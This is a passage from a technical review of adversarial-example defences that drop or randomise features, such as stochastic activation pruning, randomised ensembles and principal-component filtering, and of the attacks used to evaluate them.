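Another limit of the test, which favours the attacker, is that it changed the features directly. Attacks that change pixels to alter SPAM features transfer less often and are very slow. With a CNN, the attacker can compute the gradient for the pixels directly, so neither problem carries over to deep features. Chen and colleagues leave two further attacks for future work, one on k random features and one on the k most important features.

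### Stochastic activation pruning

Researchers have attacked a defence that drops features inside a neural network. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) proposes to protect an already trained network by randomly setting some of its activations, the outputs of its units, to zero each time it classifies an image. For a layer with activations h₁ to hₘ, the defence (SAP for short) draws r units with replacement, choosing unit j with probability

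pⱼ = |hⱼ| / Σₖ |hₖ|.

Unit j therefore survives with probability qⱼ = 1 − (1 − pⱼ)ʳ. SAP sets the other activations to zero and divides each surviving one by qⱼ, which keeps each activation's average equal to its original value. The recommended r is the width of the layer, m. With r = m, about 63% of the activations would survive if all were equally large.

SAP's designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues used many steps and averaged the gradient over ten random draws at each one. On CIFAR10, SAP's accuracy fell to 9% when each pixel could change by up to 0.015 of its range, and to 0% when the limit was 0.031. Accuracy at the larger limit was below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten. They concluded that SAP had relied on obfuscated gradients, which were too noisy for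 ordinary attacks to follow, and had not removed the adversarial examples.

These figures come from a faulty copy of the defence, though they are often cited as proof that EOT defeats random pruning. Dhillon and Carlini (2020) explain in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that SAP averages its output over many random passes, which the copy did not do. Carlini had doubled r so that the copy would drop fewer activations and stay accurate on clean images. The same attack on the correct version, which averages 100 passes, produced the attacker's chosen class less than half of the time, even after 10,000 steps.

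Attacks made on the original network without SAP did better, reaching the chosen class in 70% of cases. An attack that ignores the defence should not beat one designed for it, so Dhillon and Carlini suspected that the gradients were misleading. They then ran the image through the defended network but computed the gradient as if nothing had been dropped. This reduced accuracy to 0.1% with changes of up to 0.031. SAP is therefore still broken, but by this attack rather than by averaging over random draws.

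SAP resembles RDFS with a redrawn subset in that both drop different features each time, and an attacker who knows the method can sample as many draws as they like. But SAP drops units throughout the network, is more likely to keep large activations, and leaves the original weights unchanged. It preserves the average of each activation, so the defended network behaves much like the original and the original's gradients work well against it. RDFS trains new heads, whose average can differ from the original head. Barni and colleagues found that attacks through the original head often fail against the new ones, so an attacker would do better to take gradients from heads they trained themselves.

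A fixed secret subset differs more from SAP because it adds no noise to the gradient. The defender's classifier gives the same output every time, and the attacker is uncertain about which classifier it is. An attack on the average can fool 90% of all heads and still fail against the one the defender drew. The success of attacks on SAP therefore suggests that RDFS with a secret key may be vulnerable, but it doesn't show how secure RDFS is.

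### When the average is the wrong target

The attacker wants to fool as many classifiers as possible, and raising their average loss does not always achieve this. Suppose two linear classifiers have boundaries in perpendicular directions, each 0.8 from the image, and the attacker can move the image by up to 1. A full step straight towards either boundary fools one classifier. The average gradient points halfway between the two directions, and a full step along it moves the image only 0.71 towards each boundary, so it fools neither classifier.

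Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that PGD on the average loss can miss adversarial examples in this way. Their attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time. For each, it estimates the shortest step across the classifier's decision boundary, combines it with the change found so far, and keeps the result only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise.

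The ARC attack was tested on defences that choose one of a few neural networks at random for each prediction. One pair of networks, trained on CIFAR10 to resist attack, was 61.1% accurate under PGD on the average loss, which seemed much better than the 45.7% for a single adversarially trained network. Under ARC, the pair was only 40.7% accurate, so choosing at random had made the classifier slightly worse than the single network. The usual ways of strengthening PGD did not reveal this. With ten random restarts, the pair's measured accuracy rose to 63.0%.

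The gap was larger for three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each was about 87% accurate on adversarial examples made for the others. Picking one of the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC.

Both findings could matter for RDFS. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with normalised features, the attack on the full detector was almost perpendicular to the direction needed to attack a small subset. If the directions for different subsets differ this much from each other, the average gradient may be a poor guide, and a failed EOT attack would be weak evidence of security. An attacker could instead use a method like ARC on the substitute heads. But ARC's advantage might shrink with hundreds of heads, since one small change cannot go in hundreds of different directions. Dbouk and Shanbhag tested ARC only on ensembles of a few complete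 networks.

### Fixed and redrawn subsets under repeated queries

A fixed secret subset and a redrawn one are equally hard to fool for an attacker with a single attempt and no other information. If an attacked image fools 30% of all heads, it has a 30% chance of success in both cases. The two defences differ when the attacker can try again.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one error. If a randomised classifier is right with probability p each time, it is right N times in a row with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.7, this is 17% after five attempts and 3% after ten. A classifier that makes its random choice only once gives the same answer every time, so its chance of being right stays at 70%.

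Lucas and colleagues showed this with randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on their classes. The version that reused the same noise for every prediction was more robust to repeated submissions, however many copies it used.

They also asked whether fresh randomness helps against PGD. For smoothing and for a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model, fixed and fresh noise gave nearly the same accuracy under attack. A third defence, DiffPure, cleans images with a diffusion model. It was 88% accurate with fresh noise, 67% with a single fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two patterns. With three patterns, it was as accurate as with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning. The 21-point gap between fresh noise and a single fixed pattern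 could be a real benefit of randomness, or the changing noise could have made PGD less effective.

If the subset is fixed, the attacker can submit different images and learn from the answers. After each answer, they could discard the substitute heads that would have answered differently and attack the rest. They only need to find heads that behave similarly, so they don't have to identify the exact subset.

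*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding new random noise to a network's hidden features for every query makes such searches harder. The attacker sees the score for each class and looks for changes to the image that lower the correct class's score, but the noise can make a change that lowers the score appear to raise it. The attacker can counter this by submitting each image M times and averaging the scores, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise by a factor of √M.

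The table shows the accuracy of VGG19, a CNN, on 1,000 CIFAR10 images under three query attacks. Square changes random squares of the image, SignHunt flips the signs of pixel changes, and NES estimates the gradient from the scores of nearby images. The defence lowered clean accuracy from 96.3% to 94.9%.

| Attack | No defence, 10,000 queries | Noise, no averaging, 10,000 queries | Noise, M = 5, 5,000 queries | Noise, M = 10, 10,000 queries |
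|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1% | 58.4% | 45.5% | 23.1% |
| SignHunt | 0.3% | 42.4% | 23.0% | 17.0% |
| NES | 16.6% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 86.0% |

Averaging ten answers more than halves the remaining accuracy under Square and SignHunt, without any additional queries. It makes NES less effective, probably because NES already averages over many nearby images and can now take fewer steps with the same number of queries. Even with averaging, the noise stops some attacks that would almost always succeed against the undefended network.

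A fixed subset adds no such noise, so query attacks would probably work about as well as on an ordinary network. A subset redrawn for each query would add noise wherever the heads disagree, but it would give an attacker with a mediocre image a new chance at each attempt. Nguyen and colleagues do not count this attacker's successes, because they define an attack as successful only if the classifier's average output is wrong. An image that fools 30% of heads would usually fail by this standard, but it would probably get past a redrawn subset within a few attempts.

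The defender could compute the subset from the image and a secret key, so that the same file always receives the same answer. But the attacker could then change one pixel by a single grey level and retry with a new subset. Limiting the number of submissions would work against both attackers if the defender can recognise who is submitting them.

Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot send queries. This is plausible if a forensic examiner keeps the software private, but hardly plausible for an online service. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing evaluation should at least allow queries and assume that the attacker knows the architecture and the training method.

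### A random choice of classifiers for every prediction

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (Memarzadehsaghezi, Madani and colleagues, 2026) introduces RESSAP, a defence that trains classifiers on different subsets of features and adds noise to the training data. Each time it classifies an input, it picks about a third of the classifiers at random and adds up their class probabilities. The subsets contain the features that rank highest for importance, for robustness to noise, or for both, rather than features chosen at random, so an attacker with similar data could probably reconstruct them.

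The study tests only one attack, Multi-Line Search, a query attack that moves an input along several feature directions and uses binary search to find the decision boundary. The data were synthetic, with 600 examples and ten features. The attack always fooled an ordinary SVM but fooled RESSAP only 32.5% of the time. RESSAP was also more accurate on clean data, at 96.5% compared with the SVM's 94.2%.

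Hardly any of this improvement comes from the random choice of classifiers. Without it, the attack succeeded 35.6% of the time, and clean accuracy was the same. Careful feature selection mattered much more, since the attack succeeded 51.5% of the time without it.

A randomised classifier can also easily disrupt binary search, because one inconsistent answer can send the search to the wrong side of the boundary. An attacker could repeat each query and take the majority answer, but Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues did not test this. They did not run EOT or a transferred attack either, so the study provides little evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who adapts to it.

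### Attacks written by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time to write, which may be one reason why so few studies of random feature selection include them. AI agents can now do part of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), a combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as exercises and 37% of defences in real research code, a group that includes SAP. In an earlier version by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses* lists the published results for each defence. The newest model in them is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so current agents can probably break considerably more.

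## Whether fewer features help when the attacker knows which ones

Once the attacker has the key, dropping features helps only if it makes the head itself harder to fool. Barni and colleagues call an attack without the key "semi white-box", because the attacker has the CNN but not the subset. Neither their tests nor the "match" test on network traffic included a fully white-box attack, in which the attacker also has the key.

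Other researchers have studied whether dropping features makes a classifier more robust when nothing is secret. Most dropped input features, such as the words of an e-mail or the pixels of an image. RDFS drops deep features, and the attacker can still change every pixel, so results for input features may not apply to it.

### Fewer directions, but also fewer signals

An attacker cannot exploit an input feature that the classifier ignores. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that many small changes to the inputs add up, which implies that the total change is smaller when there are fewer inputs. Some features are also fragile: they improve accuracy a little but let a small change move the score a lot. Removing them should make the classifier more robust.

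An attacker can fool a classifier that relies on few features by changing just those few. If a spam filter looks for only five words, a spammer can evade it by misspelling those five.

A linear classifier shows when each argument applies. Suppose it adds up K features, each equal to 1 for a certain input, and changes its decision when the sum reaches zero. The attacker has to lower the sum by K, so the sizes of the individual changes add up to at least K (the L1 distance), their Euclidean length (L2) is at least √K, and the largest of them (L∞) is at least 1. Dropping half of the features halves the minimum L1 distance and leaves the minimum L∞ distance unchanged. It reduces the minimum L2 distance by 29%, as in the Gaussian model with independent features. When all features are equally good, using fewer never makes this classifier harder to fool.

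Now suppose that ten features are useful and have weights of 1, while 90 are useless but have weights of 0.1 because the classifier fitted noise in its training data. Dropping the useless ones raises the smallest L∞ change from 0.53 to 1, but it raises the smallest L2 change by only 4% and does not affect the smallest L1 change. The benefit of dropping features therefore depends on which ones the defender drops and which norm limits the attacker.

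### Spam filters and PDF malware

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, start from earlier findings that a smaller vocabulary may not reduce a spam filter's clean accuracy but can reduce the number of words a spammer has to change. They propose to choose the features θ that maximise

G(θ) + λS(θ),

where G is clean accuracy, S is the average number of changes an attacker needs to evade the classifier, and λ sets the importance of S. One version of their algorithm starts with no features and adds one at a time. For each candidate, it trains a classifier and simulates attacks on it.

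They tested this version on spam, using a linear SVM and 100 to 400 of 500 words. Without an attack, it detected about as much spam as ordinary feature selection, which maximises G alone, but under attack it detected significantly more at the same false alarm rate of 1%. So two classifiers that use the same number of words and have similar clean accuracy can differ in how easy they are to evade.

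Neither list made the filter secure. A spammer could evade it almost every time by changing up to 20 words, even when attacking an imitation of the filter trained on just 500 e-mails. A spammer using the imitation still had to know which words the filter used.

In a second test, Zhang and colleagues detected malicious PDF files by counting keywords, using subsets of 23 to 91 of the 114 available. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF but may corrupt the file by removing them. The new method mostly chose keywords that are more common in malicious files, since the attacker cannot make them rarer. It usually did better than ordinary feature selection, but few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier exactly.

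Spammers can also replace a word with one that the filter ignores, such as "money" with "cash". Li and Vorobeychik (2014), in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, simulated this on e-mails from the company Enron. They trained four types of classifier on 5 to 1,000 of 3,000 features, and limited both the spammer's queries and how much it could change a message. The classifiers generally needed more features to reach their lowest error under attack than without one. Larger groups of interchangeable words made the attacks more damaging.

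Li and Vorobeychik also trained a classifier to balance the benefits of using few features against the risk of evasion. It used more features as the spammer's query limit rose. Another of their remedies reduces the number of features by merging interchangeable words into one feature without dropping any. This often worked well on the Enron data but relatively poorly on another collection of e-mails.

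Substitution matters less for deep features than for words in a spam filter. Spammers have to convey their message in words, so it matters which words the filter ignores. An attacker who alters an image has to preserve the picture, but a given change to its pixels is equally visible whichever deep features the classifier uses.

### Total change and change per feature

Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection*, dispute that feature selection weakens classifiers. They consider it unfair to compare the total change an attacker needs when one classifier has many more features than another. They instead divide the smallest successful change by the largest possible change. For K features with values between 0 and 1, the largest possible change is K in L1 distance, √K in L2 and 1 in L∞.

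They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten sevens from nines, with a penalty that removes the least useful pixels, and attacked each version with full knowledge of it. Reducing the input from 784 pixels to 10 cut the smallest L1 change needed to fool the classifier to a third and slightly reduced the L2 change. After dividing these changes as their formula specifies, however, they reported an L1 change 4 times as large as before, an L2 change 7 times as large and an L∞ change 10 times as large. The L1 figure does not fit the formula, which gives about 26 times. Accuracy fell by about 4.5%.

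In the example with equally good features, the divided distances are the same for every K. The increases that Bao and colleagues found must therefore come largely from keeping the best pixels, which a random draw does not do.

Whether the division is appropriate depends on what the attacker has to preserve. A spammer who must change three words instead of nine has an easier task, however many words the filter uses. Bao and colleagues argue that attacks on small feature sets are easier to detect, and they found that the attacked inputs differed more from genuine ones statistically. The division is hardly needed for RDFS, because the image has the same number of pixels at every K, so one can compare the pixel changes directly.

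### Keeping only the main principal components

Another defence replaces the pixels with their first K principal components. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, explain why this should help a linear classifier. Components that vary little need large weights to influence the score, so an attacker can exploit them with small changes, as with the low-variance combination in the two-feature Gaussian example. Removing these components discards some information the classifier could use, but it hinders the attacker much more.

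The table shows how much larger a change the attacker needed to fool the classifier on 60% of inputs. The first three rows are for handwritten digits, and the last is for recognising a person's activity from smartphone sensors.

| Classifier | Attacker | Components kept | Clean accuracy, before → after | Increase in the change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Unaware of the defence | 80 of 784 | 91.5% → 90.6% | 25 times |
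| Linear SVM | Knows the defence | 80 of 784 | 91.5% → 90.6% | 6 times |
| Fully connected network | Knows the defence | 40 of 784 | 97.5% → 96.7% | 1.7 times |
| Linear SVM, activities | Knows the defence | 70 of 561 | 96.7% → 94.4% | 1.5 times |

The linear SVM for digits became harder to fool even for an attacker with full knowledge, who needed an L2 change of 0.95 instead of 0.16 to make it misclassify half of the test images. But testing with only the unaware attacker would have made the defence look four times as effective as it was. The neural network gained much less, and Bhagoji and colleagues report only a marginal gain for a CNN.

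Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, repeated the test with 26 fully connected networks that used between 9 and 784 components. They attacked each network directly, looking for the smallest change to an image that produced a chosen wrong label. The network with 25 components was the hardest to fool and required nearly three times as large a change as the network with all 784.

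An ordinary CNN without any defence was more accurate and even harder to fool, requiring an average L2 change of 2.05. To separate the effect of the components from that of the architecture, Carlini and Wagner reduced each image to its main components, converted these back into an image and trained a CNN on the result. This CNN was no more robust than one trained on the original images. Reducing images to their main components therefore made a weak architecture less vulnerable but did not help a better one.

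The type of component also affects robustness. *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) compares ordinary components with sparse ones, each of which combines only a few pixels. Under white-box attacks with an L∞ limit, classifiers with sparse components stayed accurate at perturbation sizes where those with ordinary components failed. Keeping more components improved clean accuracy but added more fragile features.

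Taking a random subset of deep features might also remove some fragile directions by chance. The least variable unit-length combination of the kept features varies at least as much as the least variable one in the full set, because the full set already includes every combination of the kept features. But a random draw also discards useful features, and a more stable score doesn't help if it is much closer to the boundary.

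### Removing the deep features that attacks change most

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *DeepCloak*, removed the deep features that adversarial examples changed most. For each of many training images x, they made an adversarial example x′ and measured how much each feature g changed, |g(x′) − g(x)|. They summed these changes over all images and set the features with the largest totals to zero just before the network's last layer. They did not retrain that layer.

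The main test used a CNN with 164 layers and 256 deep features, trained on CIFAR10. The attack was FGSM.

| Features removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3% | 29.6% |
| 1% | 93.7% | 39.2% |
| 2% | 91.3% | 42.3% |
| 4% | 89.5% | 41.5% |
| 6% | 90.2% | 41.7% |

Removing two or three features raised accuracy under attack by almost ten points, but removing more than 2% did not raise it further. Other networks gained less. With 10% of the features removed, accuracy under attack rose from 23.6% to 26.3% for VGG, from 25.5% to 29.7% for a wide residual network, and from 55.9% to 58.4% for a small CNN on handwritten digits.

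The attack does not appear to have been adaptive. Gao and colleagues describe making one set of adversarial examples and testing it on every version of the network, so the gains measure how often those examples fail to transfer to the altered networks. An attacker who knew which features were missing could compute FGSM through the altered network and would no longer waste part of the perturbation on features that the network ignores.

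Gao and colleagues call the removed features unnecessary, but on the 164-layer network, removing just 2% of the features lowered clean accuracy by three points. The defence selects features to remove by the absolute size of their change, so it may pick some that simply have large values and that the classifier needs. Retraining the last layer might have recovered some of that accuracy.

A defender who keeps 30 of 1,728 features at random has a 74% chance of keeping none of the most fragile 1%. However, a random draw removes sturdy features as often as fragile ones, so the expected share of fragile features does not change. Removing fragile features deliberately lowers this share but gives up the secrecy of a random draw.

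The more recent *Adversarial LassoNet* (2026) identifies fragile input features during training. It computes the small perturbation that raises the loss most and uses it to decide which features to drop, so that the remaining ones stay predictive when the input changes slightly.

### Twelve input features for an intrusion detector

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2026) makes the strongest recent claim for small feature sets. elShehaby and Matrawy tested about 2,200 configurations of a network intrusion detector. They ranked 123 input features by how well each separates the classes of traffic, then trained networks on the top 12, 30, 50, 75 or 100, or on all of them. The five networks had one to five hidden layers. The attacker knew the whole model and could use FGSM, BIM or PGD to change every feature the model used.

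With 12 features, the five networks were 99.5 to 99.7% accurate on traffic without adversarial changes. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks found, were between 0.960 and 0.978. With 30 features, the F1 scores were at least 0.995. Most of this difference doesn't show up in accuracy, probably because the test data contain far more normal traffic than attacks.

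With 30 or more features, the attacks generally succeeded more often as the number of features grew. But at perturbation limits of 0.1 and 0.3, they succeeded more often with 12 features than with 30. elShehaby and Matrawy suggest that when the decision depends on so few features, even a small change disturbs the most important ones. Both arguments about dropping features therefore seem to apply in this experiment, but at different numbers of features.

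Part of the trend above 30 features comes from limiting the attack on each feature separately, which lets an attacker make a change twice as long overall with 123 features as with 30. The same effect appears in the example with 90 useless features, where dropping them helped most under an L∞ limit. A limit on the total change might have produced a weaker trend.

elShehaby and Matrawy recommend one hidden layer, about 30 features and ReLU. At a limit of 0.5, attacks on this network succeeded less than 30% of the time. They succeeded more than half the time against deeper ReLU networks that used all features and had undergone adversarial training. Since the networks differed in depth as well as in features, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the feature count.

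It may also overstate the robustness of the recommended network. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute ReLU's advantage to gradient masking, in which zero gradients prevent the attack from finding a useful direction. Athalye and colleagues broke several defences that relied on gradient masking, and an attack that doesn't use gradients might succeed here too.

The features in this study were the best ones available, and how they are chosen affects robustness. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares four ways of reducing features under poisoning, backdoors and perturbations that each work on many inputs. Ranking features by how much the classifier depends on them, or by how much information each gives about the class, improved robustness most consistently. The effects of using principal components or eliminating features step by step varied more with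 the classifier and the attack.

### Measuring a random subset directly

For RDFS, the relevant quantity is the smallest pixel change that fools the head itself. If the head is linear, with weights a and score g(x), the smallest Euclidean change is approximately

|g(x)| / ‖JᵀSᵀa‖.

Here S selects the K features and J records how strongly each deep feature responds to each pixel. The numerator is the image's margin, and the denominator is the score's sensitivity to the pixels. Dropping features changes both. A smaller K makes the head harder to fool only if the sensitivity falls by a larger factor than the margin. Whether this happens depends on the frozen network and has to be measured.

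An experiment could test this by training heads for many random keys at each number of features K, from a handful up to all N, and attacking each head through the frozen network with full knowledge of its key. The heads should have the same training data and false alarm rate, and the attacks should start from the same images. The baseline should be the retrained head with all N features, not the original head.

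The attack should keep increasing the change to the image until it succeeds. If it fails however large the change, the likely cause is a lack of usable gradients, which can happen with a Gaussian-kernel SVM when an image is far from the support vectors. Attacks that use only the head's outputs, rather than its gradients, could check for this.

The results should include how much they vary between keys and the share of images fooled at each perturbation size. The share is needed at each size because one head can be more robust to small changes and another to large ones, as in the two-feature Gaussian example. If smaller changes are enough to fool heads with 30 features than the head with all N, a leaked key would leave the defender worse off than if they had retrained the head without dropping any features.
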